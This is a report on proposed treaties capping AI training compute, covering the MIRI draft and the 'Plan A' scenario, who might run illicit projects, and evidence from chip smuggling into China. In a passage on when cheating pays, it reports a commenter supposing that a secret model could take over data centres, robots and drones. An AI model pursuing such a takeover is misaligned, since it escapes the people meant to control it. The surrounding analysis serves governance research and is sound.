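# Illicit AI projects under international limits on computing power, and the risk that remains

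## What would an agreement limiting AI computing power forbid?

Researchers have proposed international treaties to limit AI computing power, but no government has signed one. Member states would promise not to train AI models beyond a certain size or ability, and would check on one another by counting and monitoring the specialised chips that such training needs. The proposals usually begin with the United States and China, where most of the leading developers work, and add other countries later. Their main purpose is to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, until researchers know how to keep it under control.

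Even if both governments signed an agreement and kept to it, AI development could continue out of sight in a company that deceives its own government, in a country that never joined, or on chips that nobody counted. An illicit project is any AI development that the agreement forbids or aims to prevent, including work in countries that never joined and so have broken no promise. A covert project is an illicit project that its sponsor tries to keep secret. No agreement of this kind exists yet, so the only evidence about such projects is indirect, from chip smuggling, the history of arms control, technical studies and explicit models.

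### Why chips are the point of control

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them and experiment on them. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The capacity of a cluster of chips is the number of operations it can perform per second. This is often measured against Nvidia's H100, a chip that can perform 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI work. One H100-equivalent, or H100e, is that much capacity on any hardware. Size relates to capacity as distance does to speed, so a small cluster can finish a large run if nobody interrupts it for long enough.

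A developer also needs data and good methods, but people can carry these across a border as files or in their heads, and a state cannot prove that it has deleted its copy. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that draw a lot of electricity. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for controlling them on the grounds that frontier training requires compute, in amounts that have roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and that the large data centres holding it are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

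The chips also come from only a few firms, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips are made with one family of its processes, which probably only two or three plants can run. The Dutch firm ASML is the sole maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. China is building a partly separate supply chain, in which Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC makes them. Scher and colleagues still think monitoring production is quite feasible, though they expect production to become less concentrated the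 longer governments wait.

Inspectors at chip factories see only new chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total, so older chips would still matter even when new ones far outnumber them. If this is right, the parties to an agreement would have to find the chips that firms have already sold, which is much harder than monitoring TSMC.

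### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, has fifteen articles with commentary and is modelled largely on arms control treaties. They describe its numbers as best guesses. States that join are called parties, and all others are non-parties. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body under the council would do the daily work.

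Anyone in a party state may train a model using less than 10²² FLOP without asking permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must report the run in advance, open their code and data to inspection, use only techniques from an approved list and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, though the technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Models that existed before the agreement began have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP of further training. Many of these models have public weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) that nobody can recall, but a state can still try to prevent large improvements to the models.

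These limits would have restricted AI development immediately. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the amount at which the ban would begin. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because better methods could get more capability out of each operation. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas the operations can be counted.

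To enforce a cap on the size of runs, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each party must find every cluster above 16 H100e on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. It must also keep a register of chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners need approval to move chips and a certificate to destroy them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement likens such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab, so almost no hobbyist would own one. Chips count as a cluster if they share a site, if the links between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owner networks them to work on a task together. The definition sets no limit on memory, which matters for anyone trying to train across many small sites.

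The figure of 16 comes from calculating how long that many chips would take to reach the agreement's thresholds. An H100 runs about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, and a competent team might use half of that capacity, for a useful rate of about 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen chips would then perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins. An owner who stays just under the registration limit can therefore break the ban only very slowly.

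A hidden cluster of about 130 H100e would exceed the FLOP ceiling in three months. A cluster of 10,000 would exceed it in a little over a day, if it lost no efficiency at the larger scale. The ceiling is therefore hardly an obstacle to a large hidden cluster, and the main protection is the register.

Registered chips can still do forbidden work, so parties also accept chip-use verification, which checks that declared chips do only what the rules allow. The main task is to distinguish training a new model from running a finished one (inference). Inspectors might use cameras, readings of power and network traffic, devices on the chips themselves, or a second run of a declared job to compare results. If these methods do not give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December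 2026) that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, and that a training pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Shutting data centres would make the agreement far more expensive but not necessarily easier to cheat on, because it is easier to check that a data centre is off than to check what a running one is doing.

The draft has a presumption against selling AI chips or the equipment to make them to non-parties, while chip sales among parties normally go through. A firm in a non-party state could still rent monitored chips over the internet. MIRI hopes that access to hardware will draw countries in. The draft also restricts research that would make powerful AI possible with less compute, and it permits action against violators that can escalate to military force. Unauthorised development beyond the limits counts by definition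 as an attempt at superintelligence, so no one would have to prove what a violator intended.

### Plan A

The second reference case is *AI 2040* ("Plan A"), a year-by-year scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, of how governments could handle the arrival of superintelligence well. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction, in the post that launched it on 9 July. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

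*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes how such an agreement would work. The two governments first take joint control of new chips by instructing the few firms that design and make them to ship only to licensed customers, while auditors from both countries watch the factories. Next they trace existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments trace the rest through sales records. The planners expect to find 98.5 percent, and they assume that a cheating government would use the missing 1.5 percent for the most dangerous project it could manage. The governments move all the chips they find to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other side may audit, with equipment that shows each government what the other's chips are doing. Astral Codex Ten estimates that this equipment is one to two years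 away.

So far this resembles the MIRI draft under other names, but here companies may resume training stronger models at the whitesites from the early 2030s, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together at the same rate. The companies stop in the mid-2030s, when the models are about as capable as the most able humans, and plan to spend about ten years using them to work out how to make stronger systems safe. Other countries accept the rules in return for access to the models and a share of the wealth.

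The objection that led Scher and colleagues to count FLOP applies here too. If nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, a ceiling on capability is hard to enforce in advance. The Plan A team can accept more of that uncertainty because their safety case rests mainly on containment. The models stay in guarded data centres under constant watch, which should contain any dangerous capabilities that nobody expected. Scher and colleagues would rather avoid creating such a model. Neither approach protects against a model that somebody trains on chips outside the system.

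The two plans also differ on whether to share research. MIRI would restrict the research that matters most for capability, while the Plan A team would have frontier training centres publish their architectures and training methods. Rodriguez and Cox, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), explain that this openness is meant to speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and make the deal easier to enforce. A hidden team could also use what the centres publish.

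### Where diplomacy stands

As of December 2026, no treaty caps compute. In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The official texts also include a channel for reporting AI incidents (quoted in ChinaTechNews 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent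 says*). The dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and those chips are the hardware that a treaty would put under joint control. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the Plan A team gives its plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

### Residual risk

Scher and colleagues name two threats that could defeat their own draft: countries outside the agreement, and covert state projects inside it. Residual risk is the chance of serious harm from illicit projects that remains after the agreement is working as designed. It leaves out the danger that the agreement collapses, or that a party openly withdraws (the MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice), or that a licensed project goes wrong. For a given period it is roughly a product of three chances:

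*residual risk ≈ P(an illicit project exists) × P(nobody stops it in time, given that it exists) × P(it reaches a dangerous capability, given that nobody stops it)*

Multiplying the three chances slightly overstates the risk, because a project could develop a dangerous capability without causing a disaster. If, for illustration, the chances were 50, 40 and 10 percent, the residual risk would be 2 percent. Halving any one of them would halve the result, so an agreement with mediocre detection might still be tolerable if hidden projects had too few chips to make much progress.

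These factors affect one another. A bigger project is more likely to produce something dangerous but is also easier to find, and a good chance of being found may persuade a government not to start. The risk also depends on the period considered, since a risk that looks small for one year may not be small over twenty. The later questions cover the factors in turn, starting with who would have the motive and the means to run such a project.

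## Who might break or avoid the rules, even if the main powers trust each other?

Even if the United States and China had good reason to trust each other, neither could guarantee that a third country would comply, and neither would know everything that companies and agencies did on its own territory. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Nobody knows how much longer that developer would need to reach superintelligence.

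Both plans therefore try to bring in more countries. Plan A would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, according to Rodriguez and Cox. But even near-universal membership leaves gaps. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea built them after joining.

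An illicit project could have five kinds of sponsor: a party's own government, an agency or company acting without its leaders' knowledge, a non-party state, a party working through a non-party, and a criminal or private group.

### Sponsors inside a member state

A party's own government would have far more computing power to draw on than any other potential violator. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. The gap in computing power is wider because American chips are faster. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts 77 percent of compute capacity in the United States and 12 percent in China. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would be 0.7 percent of CSIS's American total or about 2 percent of its Chinese total, roughly the size of a bookkeeping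 error.

A government could also undermine the search for its own chips. Under the MIRI draft, each party finds and gathers the chips on its territory while inspectors from other parties watch. Scher and colleagues concede that this may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately makes its own search fail. The officials who would normally look for undeclared chips would then be helping to hide them. The government would do this to gain a military or economic lead, or because it feared the other side was already cheating. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips.

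An agency or company acting alone has a harder task, since it must deceive its own government as well as foreign inspectors. Military and intelligence agencies are probably best placed to do this. Many run data centres well above the 16 H100e limit and do not want outsiders in them. The MIRI draft partly accommodates this by using more automated checks and giving foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites. An agency head who thought the country's leaders were naive about their rival could use the same secrecy to hide a project from those leaders.

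A company would break the rules for profit. It could hold back chips before the register opens, or disguise forbidden training on declared chips as permitted work. Local officials who depend on the company for jobs and tax revenue might help it mislead the national regulator. The company would be most vulnerable to its own staff, because any engineer on the project could report it, and the draft protects whistleblowers. A government that discovers a forbidden training run on its territory must halt it and tell the agreement's technical body. It might hesitate, since the other side could easily suspect that it had ordered the run.

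### Countries outside the agreement

A state outside the agreement could work in the open, but it would have much less hardware than the United States. RAND's figures leave about 11 percent of computing capacity for all countries besides the United States and China, which is nearly as much as China has alone. The largest clusters and the vast majority of the best models are in the United States and China, according to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*.

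Replacing that hardware would be difficult. In a post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips. Such a country would have to rely on the chips it already owned, which wear out, and any it could smuggle in. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, and notes that most of them depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

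Taiwan is home to the chipmaker TSMC, but its disputed status complicates signing a treaty. It is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles and admits international nuclear inspectors under a separate arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar approach for chips.

Countries outside an agreement can also weaken it without attempting superintelligence themselves. A company in a member state could move its forbidden research to a country without inspectors. Member governments could secretly do the same, and MIRI worries that even the possibility would reduce trust among members.

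Researchers may emigrate too. Few people can advance the most capable models, so even a handful of arrivals could greatly help a small programme. In a companion post on covert projects, MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. The post's guess is that if the best 500 stopped work, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. This assumes that people still do most of the research. A country outside the agreement would need fewer emigrants if it had AI models that could do much of that research.

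Scientists who stay in non-party countries could keep improving chips and algorithms, which would reduce the size of the cluster needed for dangerous work. Much of this research needs little computing power. MIRI cites an early study which found that researchers had developed and tested about two-thirds of the recent AI innovations it examined with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A country with few chips could therefore contribute a good deal, although MIRI thinks it would need many years to cancel out the members' advantage in hardware. It might also produce a model more capable than any in the member states. If somebody copied that model into a member state, chips that inspectors had approved for running existing models could be used for something much more dangerous.

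Some countries may also decide not to join. Firms in non-party states would not have to pay for compliance, so they could undercut firms that did. This would give companies in undecided countries a reason to lobby against joining. Firms already outside would have a further reason, since they could earn enormous profits by developing AI close to superintelligence and would not have to pay for the damage if it killed everyone. Members must also monitor non-parties. This burden is greatest at the start, when there are many countries to watch and few to share the work, and it falls hardest on small countries with little intelligence capacity of their own.

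Each country that stays out makes joining less attractive to the next. But MIRI argues that an agreement can still work without every country, provided that its members control chips, factories and cloud access and use incentives and penalties to get others to join. The argument is more convincing for hardware than for research, because members can withhold chips but can't stop emigrants from taking their knowledge with them.

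A member government could also partner with a country outside the agreement. The member would supply money, researchers and methods, and the partner would supply a site that inspectors had no right to enter. Companies could split the work further. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second to operate chips remotely in a third. Their draft holds each member state responsible for its own part, but investigators would still have to connect records from three jurisdictions, any of which might refuse to cooperate.

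The partners would struggle most to get chips. Moving registered chips abroad requires approval, so they would need chips that were already outside the agreement or that smugglers could deliver. Smuggling networks already exist. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The member government would also have to trust its partner, which could expose the project or keep the finished model for itself.

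### Criminal and private groups

A reader of MIRI's post on covert projects asked how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. Cartels have a lot of money, an interest in unusual weapons and a long record of surviving attempts to destroy them. The reader expected a ban to leave large numbers of chips with no legal use, and thought that a surprising number of AI researchers would defect to such a group. Superintelligence would be a very tempting prize if everyone else had stopped pursuing it. The only remedy the reader could think of was recognising the cartels as something like states and getting them to sign the agreement.

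MIRI replied that this is a non-trivial problem but disputed both premises. It argued that chips would keep a legal market, because the draft lets people keep running existing models on monitored chips, and that governments would crack down hard on smuggling. It also argued that few people know how to develop a frontier model. Some of them might defect, but most would face strong pressure from colleagues and friends not to, and governments would intervene as they do against terrorist recruitment.

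The point about know-how seems the stronger of the two. Whether a surplus of chips appears depends on verification. If inspectors could not tell permitted work from forbidden work, the draft would have operators switch their chips off, which would give the owners more reason to sell them illegally. The cost of chips would not protect the agreement either. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 10,000 of them would cost roughly $310 million and 100,000 about $3.1 billion, before the smugglers' mark-up and the cost of buildings and electricity. A rich criminal organisation could perhaps afford the smaller cluster, but would find it much harder to recruit a competent team and keep it quiet for a year or more.

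A private group could do serious harm with much less computing power. The Brookings article warns that specialised tools for designing proteins and viral vectors (viruses that deliver genes into cells) might help a malicious group make a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread. Such a group would not need to train a frontier model, so limits on large training runs would do little to stop it.

### When cheating pays

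These sponsors face the same basic calculation, though they would put very different numbers into it:

*cheating pays when P(success) × gain > P(caught) × penalty*

Suppose a government expects that other countries would catch a covert project 60 percent of the time, always early enough to stop it. A project that escaped notice would have a one in four chance of working, so the overall chance of success is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percent. If the penalty for being caught is 50 units, the expected penalty is 30. While other countries are still improving their own models legally, success might put the cheater only slightly ahead and be worth 100 units. The expected gain is then 10, which is less than the expected penalty, so cheating is not worthwhile. If everyone else has stopped improving their models, the same success might put the cheater years ahead and be worth 400 units. The expected gain is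 then 40, so cheating becomes worthwhile even though the chances of detection and success have not changed.

Better detection lowers the expected gain from cheating and raises the expected penalty. If the chance of being caught rose from 60 to 70 percent, the chance of success would fall to 7.5 percent. The expected gain would drop from 40 to 30 and the expected penalty would rise from 30 to 35, so cheating would no longer be worthwhile.

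MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an attempt less likely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens penalties for trying. Punishment should work fairly well on company executives, who can go to prison, and on governments with a lot of trade to lose. It would have less effect on a cartel whose leaders already face life sentences, or on a state already under heavy sanctions. Against these groups, members would have to rely mainly on denial, which in practice means keeping them from getting chips and skilled people.

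People disagree about which agreement to choose partly because a covert project gains more when others stop. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post, a commenter proposed destroying the factories and machines that make AI chips, along with many of the chips themselves. A member of the Plan A team replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A, where legal development continues, but might give it a large one under a long halt. In this account, a covert project could have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times better between 2030 and 2040 and be a few years from automating AI research, while diplomats were still arguing about how to restart legal work. The team member did not think it was obvious which plan would work better.

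The commenter thought the effect might be the opposite. Under Plan A, a secret model smarter than any legal one could plan to take over existing data centres, robots and drones. In a world without them, it would have to start by building robots and chip factories, and other countries would probably notice and bomb them. So a halt makes a lead in AI rarer and more valuable, but it may also leave the leader with less to use it on. The second effect would disappear if a superintelligence could gain power without much visible industry.

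### Would governments that signed want to cheat?

The same commenter doubted that either main signatory would attempt a covert project, reasoning that a government willing to accept Plan A, let alone destroy its own chip industry, would be afraid of AI. It would also know that spies would probably find the project (the commenter put the chance above 70 percent) and that other countries would then very likely bomb it. The commenter could not see who else could attempt a project with 100,000 hidden chips.

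Fear of losing control of a model reduces the expected gain from building it. Suppose the government in the earlier example still values a successful model at 400 units but sees a 10 percent chance that the model escapes control, causing a loss of 2,000. The gain from success is now 0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 2,000, or 160. With the project's 10 percent chance of success, the expected gain is 16, well below the expected penalty of 30. Leaders who shared MIRI's view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would expect a large loss from success, so they would not want the project to succeed even if they were certain of escaping detection.

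Another participant replied that fear only changes how strict the limit is. Two frightened governments would agree on a lower ceiling, but each could still gain power over the other by going slightly above it. The cheater would get all of the advantage but share the added danger with everyone else. The commenter answered that countries sometimes keep their word out of honour, even when cheating would serve them better. The other participant accepted this but called honour a separate reason. On that view, fear determines how strict a limit the parties want, and honour, transparency and similar things determine whether they keep to it.

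The two are partly about different projects. Fear is a good reason not to secretly rush to build superintelligence, but a much weaker reason not to train a model slightly stronger than the rules allow. Small violations could still be dangerous, because a new model might be more capable than its makers expected, and a government that went slightly over the limit without harm might well go further.

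The claim that nobody else could attempt a large project is also doubtful, though it may be true of companies and criminals. If countries other than the United States and China have, between them, nearly as much capacity as China, some of them could probably gather 100,000 chips, and a country that hadn't joined the agreement would not have to hide them. The claim holds only if nearly all the countries with many chips join.

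Leaders also don't always want what is good for their country. Another commenter on the launch post objected that the scenario explains why the deal would benefit China but not why Xi Jinping and his inner circle would accept it, since it might make ordinary citizens richer while reducing the leaders' own power. Someone replied that without a deal those leaders would probably lose the race to the United States, and could then lose their power or their lives. That gives them a reason to sign but a weaker reason to comply, because a successful secret project would remove the same danger.

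The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, goes much further. It argues that Beijing favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat and gain an advantage over countries where the rule of law generally holds, and it points to China's military build-up and its planning for an invasion of Taiwan. The build-up and planning are evidence of rivalry and make an attempt to exploit an agreement more believable, but they are weak evidence of whether Chinese leaders would risk creating something they could not control. MIRI responds to the objection that China always breaks its word by proposing verification designed on the assumption that any party might do so.

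A state's motives can also change after it signs. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken a rule, but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the agreement as its leaders, the technology and the balance of power change. A president who inherits the deal may be less afraid of AI than the one who signed it. Suspicion could also weaken a state's commitment. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk that another party's covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

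The discovery of a very efficient way to build superintelligence would test these motives most severely. One commenter on the launch post wanted to restrict the spread of AI research and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and vice versa. Another participant pointed out that under this arrangement both governments would learn of such a discovery, and each could use it without the other knowing. Each government would then have to be afraid enough to hold back even though it knew that the other could go ahead in secret.

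## What does chip smuggling show about how well controls hold?

An illicit AI project still has to get chips. The United States has tried since October 2022 to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, and this effort is the closest thing to a real test of how well limits on chips hold. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, and for most of this period BIS refused licences for the best chips by default.

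Large-scale smuggling seems to have started within about eighteen months. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study by the think tank IAPS, found only a limited trade and warned that it might grow. Gregory Allen, who testified to a US House committee in 2025, knew of no public evidence of large operations before October 2023, when BIS tightened the rules, but his industry sources said such operations were under way by early 2024. In mid-2024, reporters from *The Information* interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which produced evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

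### Counting chips that nobody declared

The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It puts the total smuggled through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with 90 percent confidence that the total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's, or roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time. If the top of the range is correct, China got more than half of its AI compute from smugglers. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

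A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain outside China and then reach a buyer inside China. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips at each stage and combined the results. For the first stage, it listed the diversions in 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had publicly alleged, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, since the newest chips on it count for about 2.5 H100s each. The smallest case involves a college student and six chips. Two alleged schemes make up nearly nine-tenths of the total: about 141,000 H100e linked to the American server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) and 111,000 linked to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

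Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that China received between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also multiplies the total by about 0.8 to allow for inaccurate reporting. Using the middle of each range, the adjusted total is roughly 150,000 H100e.

Most smuggling probably goes undetected, so the next step is to divide the detected amount by the share of smuggling that is detected. This share affects the result more than any other number in the calculation, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, influenced by detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching one repeat offender can reveal many earlier shipments.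 The main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, and the conclusion repeats those figures, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent. The table below uses the wider range and includes 60 percent for comparison.

| Share of diverted chips that comes to light | Implied total (150,000 H100e ÷ share) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | about 190,000 |

Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value from every range, instead of using single midpoints like these. It got a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simplified version gives a similar result and suggests that the discrepancy between the text and the note matters only at the low end.

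The 25 percent detection rate includes chips that investigators or reporters traced long after delivery, so the chance of intercepting a shipment is presumably much lower.

At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when reporters published less about the market. Each dealer probably sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of the 2024 ranges is about 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips, but a few very large dealers could make the total much higher. One of them, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth in about three months of 2025. Epoch AI then scales the result up because it assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. This method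 gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The final estimate averages the two simulations, with more weight on the export end because indictments supply specific quantities there. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both simulations have a long tail of very high values and averaging them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, so its lower end, 290,000, is higher than that of either estimate. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the two methods do not make independent errors. Both rely heavily on the same kind of investigative reporting, and five of the listed cases appear in both.

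### Earlier estimates and trade records

The resale method came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies as fronts, order large volumes directly from server makers and send part of them on to China. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figures to 2025 in *How Much Compute Does China Have*. Epoch AI's comparison follows, in H100e with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

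| Period | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The medians do not add up exactly because the distributions are skewed. Epoch AI's total is 47 percent higher in H100e but only 23 percent higher in number of chips. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which chips people smuggled, with Epoch AI assuming more of the newest ones.

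The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS model. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Customs records provide a check that does not depend on what smugglers told reporters. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. This gap covers only one transit country, but it would be wrong to add it to the total, because customs records can disagree for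 innocent reasons and some of these servers may already be on the list of alleged diversions.

### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

Prosecutors announced the Supermicro case in March 2026 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They allege that Wally Liaw (a co-founder of Supermicro), Steven Chang (a manager in its Taiwan office) and Willy Sun (a broker) had a Southeast Asian firm order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as though for its own use. A logistics company then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for China. Prosecutors give a specific value only for the servers that arrived between late April and mid-May 2025, which they say were worth at least $510 million. If those servers carried the average mix of chips in the case, they amounted to nearly 29,000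 H100e in about three weeks.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large, as EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports. Sun's plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy, but it does not establish how many servers reached China, and no court has yet decided whether Liaw took part.

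For anyone designing a treaty, the alleged methods matter as much as the quantities. Supermicro's compliance staff audited the buyer's stock in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China. In December, shortly before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and others allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to the replicas. *The Information* had already reported in December 2024, as Allen told Congress, that smugglers copied serial numbers onto other servers when they heard that an inspection was coming. Inspectors who checked the MIRI draft's chip register by reading labels could be deceived in the same way. They would need to switch machines on and test them, or at least open a random sample.

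The evidence against Megaspeed was weaker until recently. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's checks had found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is the 50,000 missing chips on Epoch AI's list. Because this gap does not show where the chips went, Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none reached China.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added to the Supermicro case by charging Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, with financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinating their shipment to China. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, notes that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. The allegation is unproven, but it is the Trump administration's most definitive against the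 company so far, according to Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026).

The new charges make it more likely that some of Megaspeed's chips ended up in China. But they may also mean that Epoch AI's estimate counts some servers twice, once under Megaspeed and once under the Supermicro case. Epoch AI treated the two as separate because it understood that Megaspeed bought from other suppliers.

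### Smaller shipments and other routes

These two cases dominate the list partly because big schemes attract investigators. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, looked for smaller transactions. In Southeast Asian trade data, it found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or about 0.5% of the value of the Supermicro purchases. In Chinese government records for July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. C4ADS also traced Megaspeed's ownership through a network of companies to people who may have ties to China.

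C4ADS thinks its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents named. The university purchases were easy to miss. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a C4ADS fact sheet, reports that buyers often placed the chips inside large orders for many products and used regional resellers with no established Nvidia licence. One state institute bought four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for a communications platform. By Epoch AI's conversion, the four together equal little more than one H100e, far below the MIRI draft's registration limit. Purchases this small would matter to a treaty only if somebody combined very many of them.

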